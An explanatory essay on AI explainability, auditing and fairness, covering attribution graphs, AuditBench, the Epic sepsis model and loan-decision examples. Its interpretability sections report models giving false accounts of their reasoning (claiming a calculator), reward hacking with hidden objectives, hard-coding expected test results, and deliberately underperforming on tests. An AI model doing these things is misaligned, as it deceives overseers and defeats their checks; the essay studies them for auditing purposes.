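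A medical example is closer to a decision about a person. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances. The graph led from her pregnancy and symptoms to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the prompt did not name, and then to other signs of the condition. When researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

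The interventions are necessary because the replacement model could reach the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model, leaving out the error terms and using prompts where the original model's next token was correct but not near-certain. The replacement's top choice matched the original's on half of these prompts. With the error terms added, the outputs always match, but only because those terms make up the difference. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but became steadily less similar after that.

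### How the model adds

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the attribution graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's last digit, 5. Together they give 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced how the model computed the answer in this longer conversation and again found the same two paths. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

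The school method is a good justification of the answer, since anyone can use it to confirm that 95 is right, but the model didn't reach the answer that way. Likewise, a language model at the bank could give a reason that would justify a refusal, even though something else had caused it.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three pieces of written reasoning. In the first, the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, and it did what it wrote, working from the square root of 64. In the second, it was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and a user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the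 suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one, but in the square-root problem the model still arrived at the right answer.

### From one prompt to others

The published cases were selected from a larger number of attempts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. Tracing a graph takes one or two hours when it goes well, and checking it can take longer.

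Some of the gaps come from the method. The graphs copy the attention patterns without explaining them, and in some tasks these patterns are an important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that is active after the letter B in the prompt, but it did not show how the model had picked out 1945. This gap matters because the studies of planted hints also use multiple-choice questions. Error terms have no interpretation, and in the graph for one deliberately garbled request they made up almost all the nodes on the garbled words. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though an output can depend on one feature suppressing another.

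If the bank traced a refusal, found a feature for the postcode and changed the decision by suppressing that feature, it would have good evidence that the postcode mattered in that case. If no such feature appeared in the graph, the postcode might still have influenced the decision through attention or an error term. Neither result would show how the model would treat other applicants.

The same behaviour can involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. To claim that a model never uses the postcode, or always uses it in the same way, the bank would have to test the model on many applications and use statistics to decide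 how many.

### Words a model is disposed to say

A more recent technique reads activations directly as lists of words. Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The technique, called the Jacobian lens, estimates which tokens an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

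J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at position t in layer ℓ, and h(final, t′) is the activation in the last layer at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, which filters out effects that occur only in one context. Multiplying a new activation by J(ℓ), and then converting the result into scores for tokens as the model itself does at the end, gives a ranked list of words.

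The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lists of its verbalizable representations also contained "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". They report that these representations form a small part of the model's activity and that the model also uses them in reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to how people can describe some of what their brains do but not, for example, how they keep their posture. If the comparison holds, it might help explain why a model can add correctly but be unable to report how.

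The lists appeal to auditors because they can contain words the model never writes. In one model trained to produce malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". But without an extension, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers call the picture it gives approximate and incomplete. A word on the list shows what the model is disposed to say, but showing that the concept affected the decision requires an intervention.

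### Searching for hidden objectives

Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find in the cosine problems, but an auditor often has none. Marks and colleagues created this situation on purpose in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on text about a fictional study that listed biases in reward models, which grade answers during training. One supposed bias was to give higher grades to recipes that include chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to act on other biases that had appeared only in the text, for example by ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy of getting high grades from reward models.

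*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried to find the objective without knowing it beforehand, and three succeeded. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique, since used by other auditors, in which the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to hide something in its replies may still reveal it when it writes as the user.

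Lindsey and colleagues later examined the mechanism and found a feature for the reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. Suppressing the group of features related to these biases cut the probability of starting a verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. However, the model's advice to put chocolate in soup came mainly through other paths, apparently as a fixed habit from training. An auditor who had traced only the soup answer could have missed much of the general strategy.

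A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests, in each of 56 models, and trained the models not to admit to it. The agent questions a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them is right. Its average success rates include:

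| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| also having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| also having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| also fixing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| also changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

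The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Their success came from the helper model, since the same techniques without it did no better than ordinary conversation. Tools that read or change activations helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group that was easier to audit, but lowered it on the models trained most strongly against disclosure. Trying to make the models more honest did harm because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

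Useful evidence did not always lead to the right guess. One model wrote the expected test results into its code and presented the code as a working solution. A feature-reading tool returned relevant evidence about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. In other cases a tool helped. The agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary conversation and in 8 with the feature-reading tool. With each of two tools that used a helper model, it succeeded in 15.

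These results don't show that access to inputs and outputs is always enough for an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another study in which auditors with only that access failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The benchmark's models may also be easier to audit than real ones, since brief training on a single behaviour can leave recognisable traces. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

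## Whether the system works correctly

A system works correctly if it meets a stated specification, with a stated error rate, over the cases it will encounter. An explanation of a single decision cannot establish that, because computing it does not require knowing what happened afterwards. The Shapley values for the woman refused a loan depend on the model, her three inputs and the baseline, but not on whether she would have repaid. LIME and the search for a counterfactual do not use that information either.

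Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 applicants with her profile. If the same baseline is used for all of them, they get the same Shapley values. These explanations are the same whether 900 of the applicants would have defaulted or only 100, though in the second case the bank has turned away 900 good customers.

The formula reflects past outcomes indirectly, because the bank built it from records of its past borrowers. A large penalty for a missed payment suggests that borrowers in those records who missed payments defaulted more often. It does not show that this is still true, or that the bank analysed the records properly.

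Some methods use outcomes. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when someone randomly shuffles the values of one input among the cases in a test set. Suppose the bank has records of 800 borrowers from before it used the formula, 100 of each kind, and that everyone with a missed payment defaulted and everyone else repaid. The formula is right about seven of the eight kinds, or 87.5% of borrowers. It wrongly refuses people in the postcode who have low incomes and no missed payments. Shuffling the missed payments lowers its accuracy to 50% on average. Shuffling the postcodes changes some decisions, but on average it corrects as many as it makes wrong, so the postcode's importance is zero.

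If the people in the postcode with low incomes and clean records had also defaulted, the formula would be right about everyone, and shuffling the postcodes would lower its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. The postcode would become important, even though the formula and everyone's Shapley values would be the same as before. But permutation importance describes a model over a whole test set and doesn't explain any individual refusal. To calculate it, the bank also has to measure the model's accuracy first, and that accuracy is more direct evidence of correctness than the importance of any input.

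### Sound reasons and right answers

A system can be right for bad reasons and wrong for good ones. Call a reason sound if it is true of the person and is real evidence of what the system is meant to predict. The woman's refusal then falls into one of four groups:

| | She would have defaulted | She would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| **The missed payment is hers** | right answer, sound reason | wrong answer, sound reason |
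| **The credit bureau confused her with someone else** | right answer, unsound reason | wrong answer, unsound reason |

An explanation that names the missed payment helps her find out which row she is in, but not which column.

A program can give a wrong answer for a sound reason without being faulty, so a single outcome is little evidence of whether it works. If 40% of people with a loan applicant's profile default, and a default costs the bank far more than it earns from a repaid loan, then refusing all of them may be sensible, even though 60% would have repaid.

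A right answer reached for an unsound reason is worrying because the system may fail on other cases. Relying on a copyright tag worked for the horse classifier only as long as horse pictures had the tag and car pictures did not. An explanation can reveal such a reason, but measuring how often the system fails because of it requires testing on new cases.

### What counts as evidence

Counting errors requires a specification of what the system should do. The bank's might read: "Among applicants for personal loans, the program should identify at least 70% of those who would fall 90 days behind within two years, and refuse no more than 15% of the others." This specifies the people, the event to predict, the period and the acceptable rate of each kind of error. A single accuracy figure would not be enough, because a program that never refused anyone would be 95% accurate if 5% of applicants defaulted.

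The test data also have to resemble the cases the system will handle, which can be hard to arrange. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and its formula refuses everyone with a missed payment. Unless loan officers sometimes overrule the formula, the bank has no recent repayment records for such borrowers, so it cannot check whether missed payments still predict default. To find out, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to absorb the losses from defaults.

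If a model's output is meant to be a probability, its users also need to know whether it is well calibrated. For example, about 20% of the applicants given a 20% risk of default should actually default. A calibrated model may still fail to distinguish high-risk applicants from low-risk ones. If 5% of applicants default, a program that gives everyone a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. With the loan formula, by contrast, a score of 40 may indicate more risk than a score of 50 without indicating how much.

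Conditions change after a test. For example, a recession could make defaults more common among people with high incomes. The bank would therefore want to test the program on data from an earlier recession and keep comparing its scores with repayments while it is in use. Monitoring is slow for loans, because the bank has to wait two years to observe a two-year outcome.

For some properties, developers can go beyond testing and use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model has the property for every possible input. In the loan formula, a missed payment changes the score by −30 − 10·P. This is negative whether P is 0 or 1, so a missed payment always lowers the score. Such proofs are much harder for large neural networks. No proof about a formula can show that people who score under 45 tend to default, because that depends on how people behave.

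Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from industry, testing bodies and applied research for *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, a white paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Some had used explanation methods successfully to find faults, check whether a model was plausible during development, and understand their data. But they saw little prospect of getting reliable statements about a system's safety from explanations. When asked how people will test AI in future, most named other methods, such as formal verification and measuring a model's uncertainty. The sample is small, but the experts' view is consistent with how explanation methods work. An explanation may reveal a real fault, but if it reveals none, that is little evidence that the system works correctly.

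Some of the experts also explained why established software testing methods do not carry over to trained models. Testers of conventional software assume that one case can represent a class of similar cases. If a payroll program calculates one ordinary salary correctly, it will probably calculate the next one correctly too. Such classes are hard to find for a trained model, whose errors can look random, so testers have to rely much more on large samples.

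### How many cases to check

Suppose an examiner draws 20 of a system's decisions at random, establishes the right answer in each case and finds no fault. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)²⁰. That is 36% for a fault rate of 5%, and 12% for a fault rate of 10%. It drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

If a check of 20 cases finds no faults, the system's fault rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. A system that decides 10,000 cases a year could get more than 1,000 wrong and still have a fair chance of passing the check.

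To rule out a fault rate of p or more, the examiner needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) cases, all of them clean:

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the examiner finds exactly one fault, she needs 473 cases instead of 299 to rule out a fault rate of 1%. These figures apply only to the population she sampled from. If a fifth of applicants live in the postcode, about 60 of her 299 cases come from there. Even if none of those 60 has a fault, the fault rate for those applicants could be as high as 4.9%. To rule out a 1% rate for them separately, she would need 299 fault-free cases from that postcode.

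Reading explanations does not reduce these numbers. Someone who reads 20 explanations and finds them all reasonable still has to find out whether the answers were right. A very simple model is a partial exception. Anyone can check the loan formula's arithmetic for all eight kinds of applicant without sampling, but learning how often each kind defaults still takes data on many borrowers.

### The Epic sepsis model

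Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, about two-thirds. Only 843 (12%) of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

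The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The researchers found 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation (IHPI), attributes the gap mainly to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

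Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that Epic and the researchers had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Both figures may therefore be accurate. But a hospital buys such a model to warn its doctors before they notice sepsis themselves, and the Michigan test comes closer to measuring whether it does.

The model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs, much like the loan formula, into a probability. Anyone with the weights could have explained every score exactly without learning that the model missed two-thirds of cases. But explanations might have exposed one of its weaknesses. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that using antibiotics as an input may have contributed to the model's poor results. A doctor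 who saw "antibiotics ordered" at the top of an explanation would have realised that the alert partly reflected her own suspicion.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, another IHPI article, the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

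Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to explain than the first, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four American health systems. The second version was more accurate at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Its greater complexity may not be the reason, because Epic had also corrected other weaknesses.

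To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Patients with sepsis | Patients above the threshold who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
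| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The 95% confidence interval for the AUC is 0.81 to 0.83 at Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth. Both intervals are narrow because the samples were large, but they are far apart. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling variation within one population, so it does not show how well the model will perform in another. The thresholds do not transfer either. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have identified fewer than 60% of its cases.

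A site with a higher AUC can also have less trustworthy alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. At every site, at least 74% of the patients who scored above the threshold did not have sepsis.

Two features of the test may have made the new version look more accurate than it is. The new version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis before then. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Doctors were also already receiving the alerts, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt the orders that later make it count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because sepsis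 rates did not change after the new version arrived.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running the new version without showing clinicians its scores. They checked the scores against three standard definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 patient visits and stays in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.94 for the definition behind federal hospital quality reports, 0.89 for the one common in research, and 0.85 for the one designed for public health surveillance, so a hospital could honestly advertise any of the three figures.

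The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission. Few of these patients had sepsis, so many were presumably easy to score. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for the research definition was only 0.75. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance over the study, which lasted less than six months. They also note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

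Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives. According to Epic, by August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Many organisations accept that a model will make mistakes and rely on a person to catch them. A loan officer who can overrule the model might be better at catching its mistakes if she sees why it gave each score. Researchers have tested this idea in experiments where people make predictions with a model's help.

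In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 1,250 people online to estimate apartment prices in New York. About a fifth had no model to help them. The others all saw the same predictions, but the model used either two inputs or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. For each of 12 apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual, with one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced these two apartments far too high.

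People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model. Participants would on average have done better by copying the model. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results.

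This case challenges the expectation that understanding a system leads to better oversight. The formula was a complete and faithful explanation, and anyone could have used it to find the mistake, which was that three bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment.

Two further experiments suggest what went wrong. In one, 1,000 new participants had to estimate the prices before they saw any model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than those who had seen one in the earlier experiments. In the final experiment, some people saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself. If so, the bank might gain more by having its loan officer write down her own view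 before she sees the score than by showing her a longer explanation. However, the participants were not professionals and may have been less alert to unusual apartments than an estate agent would be.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether a person and an AI can do better together than either can alone. They point out that earlier studies had found that explanations helped only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more. In their own experiments, on three datasets, the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Teams did better than either partner alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

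An invented example shows how this can leave the overall result unchanged. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of the program's decisions, 80 of them right:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| accepts a right decision | 70 | 75 |
| overrules a right decision | 10 | 5 |
| accepts a wrong decision | 8 | 13 |
| overrules a wrong decision | 12 | 7 |
| **right in the end** | **82** | **82** |

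With explanations, she accepts ten more of the program's decisions, five right and five wrong. She now catches seven of its mistakes instead of twelve, though the bank might be pleased that she trusts the program more.

### Explanations that make an answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations often fail to help because they are useful to a decision-maker only to the extent that they let her verify that the AI's answer is correct. On this view, describing how the AI reached its answer is not enough, and most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the method of explanation.

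A person can check a maze-solving program's route by tracing it to see whether it reaches the exit, which is much quicker than solving the maze. A list of the features that made the program turn left would not help with this check. Most tasks are more like lending. The explanation "missed payment, −35" lets the loan officer check whether the record is correct, but nothing she can look up will confirm that the applicant would default. An attribution can therefore help her catch wrong inputs, but seldom wrong predictions.

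Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways to judge whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. We can judge the outcome, meaning whether she accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, or her strategy, meaning whether relying on the AI was reasonable given what she could know at the time. A loan officer who follows a well-tested program on an ordinary application fails by the first standard if the borrower later defaults, but she may have done well by the second. When she cannot verify individual answers, the second standard is fairer, and it depends on her knowing the program's error rate for similar cases.

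Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, considers how a system's outputs can be verified. Someone can check whether a picture contains a cat by looking at it, and whether a mole is cancerous by doing a biopsy. Nobody can check in the same way that a job applicant was the best candidate, because even if she does well, someone the employer rejected might have done better. Loan decisions fall between these examples, because the bank can find out whether someone defaults, but only later and only for people it lent to.

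Together, these two accounts imply that explanations have a fairly narrow role in checking answers. Nobody needs an explanation to check an answer that is easy to check directly, as with the cat, and an explanation cannot help if the answer is impossible to check. Explanations should help most when checking an answer is possible but takes a lot of work, and the explanation reduces that work.

Some evidence supports this. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) in which explanations designed to make an AI's answers easier to check reduced overreliance and improved results. He also describes a study by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who got no explanations relied on the chatbot more, and kept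 relying on it after its answers got worse. An explanation of a puzzle can give steps that a person can follow and test, whereas the weights in a house-price formula do not. That difference may explain much of the apparent conflict with the apartment experiments.

### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Some philosophers conclude that explanations matter little as long as a system is reliable. Buijsman discusses several of them, including London (2019), who argues that insisting on explanations could harm patients if doctors had to use a less accurate system and missed diseases as a result. Doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone knew why they worked.

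Buijsman replies that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decisions, because people make those decisions. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. The 1.6-point drop may be due to chance, but copying the AI's answers would have raised their accuracy by about 30 points.

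People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time on the task and made worse decisions than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because the better AI made them careless.

These studies show that an accurate model does not guarantee good decisions, but they do not show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman accepts that the common methods, such as importance scores and counterfactuals, have improved people's use of AI little or not at all. He suspects that these methods don't produce real understanding, since people who see their results are often no better at predicting what the system will do. The apartment experiments count against this defence, because people who saw the two-input formula did predict the model better but were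 still no better at correcting it.

His other argument is that when people challenge the reasons they were given for a decision, their complaints can lead an organisation to the cause of a mistake, such as a credit bureau that mixes up its records. Explanations are therefore a useful source of error reports, but a one-sided one, because applicants who were wrongly refused a loan have a reason to complain and those who got one by mistake do not.

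Researchers disagree about how much accuracy an organisation loses by using the readable models that Rudin recommends instead of opaque ones. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, warn that readable models may be less accurate in medicine and some other fields, while Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. An organisation can measure the difference for its own task by building both kinds of model and testing them on the same cases.

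The bank can test its loan officers in the same way. It could take several hundred old applications from people it lent to before it used the program, so that it knows who repaid. It would then randomly assign officers to judge the applications unaided, with the score alone, or with the score and an explanation, and compare each group's errors with the program's own. If officers who see explanations accept more of the program's mistakes than those who see only the score, the bank should not count the explanations as a safeguard, however faithful they are.

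## Whether the system is socially acceptable

Suppose tests have shown that the bank's program predicts defaults well and that the loan officers catch most of the program's mistakes. People could still object that a bank should not judge anyone by her address, or that the program cuts one part of the city off from credit. They want a justification, which gives reasons why a decision or a rule is acceptable. The bank cannot answer them by explaining how the program reached its decisions, because they don't dispute that.

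"The program took 10 points off your score because of your postcode" is an explanation, which is true if the program did that. "People in your postcode default more often, and a bank may take that into account" is a justification. It combines a factual claim about defaults with a moral or legal claim about what banks may do, and either could be false even if the explanation is true. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* also separates both from an account of the decision-maker's motives. The bank may have added the postcode because it was cheaper than checking each applicant's rent payments, which would explain the choice without justifying it.

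### What naming the inputs takes for granted

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) argues that the usual explanations of single decisions leave out justification. A counterfactual may tell an applicant that she would have got the loan at a different address. It doesn't justify judging people by their addresses, and it is useful to her only if she accepts that the bank does so. Such explanations suit someone who cares only about her own result, but they don't help her judge whether the practice is acceptable.

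Loi and colleagues also argue that the properties of a model that matter most morally appear only across many decisions. These include how often the model is wrong, which groups suffer from its mistakes and who benefits.

The conclusion that nobody can infer a model's moral properties from explanations of individual decisions is too strong. If a truthful explanation showed that a bank had refused an applicant because of her religion, that one case would be enough to demand a justification, and it is hard to think of a good one. But most explanations name inputs such as income or address, and whether these are acceptable depends on facts that the explanation does not contain.

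### A difference between groups

Take the applicants with low incomes and no missed payments, whom the bank accepts outside the postcode and refuses inside it. Suppose 100 of them belong to group A and 100 to group B, and that 20% of group A and 80% of group B live in the postcode:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| outside the postcode (score 50, loan) | 80 | 20 |
| in the postcode (score 40, refusal) | 20 | 80 |
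| **refusal rate** | **20%** | **80%** |

The bank refuses group B four times as often as group A. It could send the same letter to all 100 people it refuses, truthfully saying that either a different address or a high income would have got them the loan. Compared with a similar applicant outside the postcode, each refused applicant has a Shapley value of −10 for the postcode and 0 for the other two inputs. The postcode acts as a proxy for the group, but none of these explanations mentions the group.

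Collecting the letters might not reveal the difference either. If 400 of these applicants belonged to group A and 100 to group B, refusal rates of 20% and 80% would produce 80 refusals in each group. Calculating the rates requires the total number of applicants from each group, including those who got their loans and had no reason to ask for an explanation.

*The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes American regulators' rule of thumb for employment, which is that any group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Here, group B's rate is only 25% of group A's. A gap like this does not prove discrimination, but Vredenburgh explains that US law requires an employer to justify its hiring practice once a troubling pattern comes to light.

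Conversely, an explanation that names a protected attribute does not by itself prove that a model is unfair. Loi and colleagues point out that designers sometimes use such an attribute to make predictions fairer. Suppose many members of group B share surnames, and most of the missed payments that the credit bureau records for them belong to someone else. The bank therefore takes off only 5 points for a missed payment if the applicant belongs to group B, instead of 30. A man from group A with a low income and a missed payment, who lives outside the postcode, scores 20. The bank could truthfully tell him that he would have scored 45 and got the loan if he had belonged to group B. That sounds like plain discrimination, but the adjustment corrects for bad records. (The law may forbid it all the same, since some legal systems restrict the use of ethnicity even for a good purpose.)

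### A health model that predicted the wrong thing

American hospitals and insurers offer extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Many use commercial models to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The model did not use race. It took data from insurance claims, such as diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicted what each patient's care would cost in the following year. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically became candidates for the extra support.

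The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The discrepancy arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including doctors' attitudes, Black patients' lower trust in the health system and barriers to care that come with poverty. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and White patients at the threshold, the share of automatic candidates who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

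A patient who asked why she had not qualified might have learned that she had seen few specialists and had low costs the year before. That explanation would have been faithful to the model, and testing the model's cost predictions would not have revealed the problem, which was the choice to predict costs. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, makes a similar point about Nora, an imaginary job applicant. An employer that finds staff turnover costly might define a good employee as one who stays a long time. An explanation that lists only Nora's features leaves out this definition, the training data and the optimisation that produced the model. People need to know about all three to discuss whether the system is justified.

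To see how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, again without race, and looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
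| active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to predict, and none did very badly on the others. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

Doctors helped decide who joined the scheme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

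The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer kept the same inputs but changed the prediction target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

### Choosing between measures of fairness

Results for each group don't settle whether a system is fair, because people measure fairness in different ways. Suppose that, among the low-income applicants without missed payments, 40% of those in the postcode would default and 10% of those outside it, whichever group they belong to. The bank's decisions then turn out as follows:

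| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| refused, would have defaulted | 8 | 32 |
| refused, would have repaid | 12 | 48 |
| got a loan and defaulted | 8 | 2 |
| got a loan and repaid | 72 | 18 |

Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, define three measures that give different verdicts here:

- Calibration requires a given prediction to mean the same risk in every group. The bank meets it, because 40% of the people it refuses and 10% of those it accepts would default, in both groups.
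- Equalised odds requires people with the same true outcome to have the same chance of each decision. The bank fails it. Of the applicants who would repay, it refuses 12 out of 84 in group A (14%) and 48 out of 66 in group B (73%).
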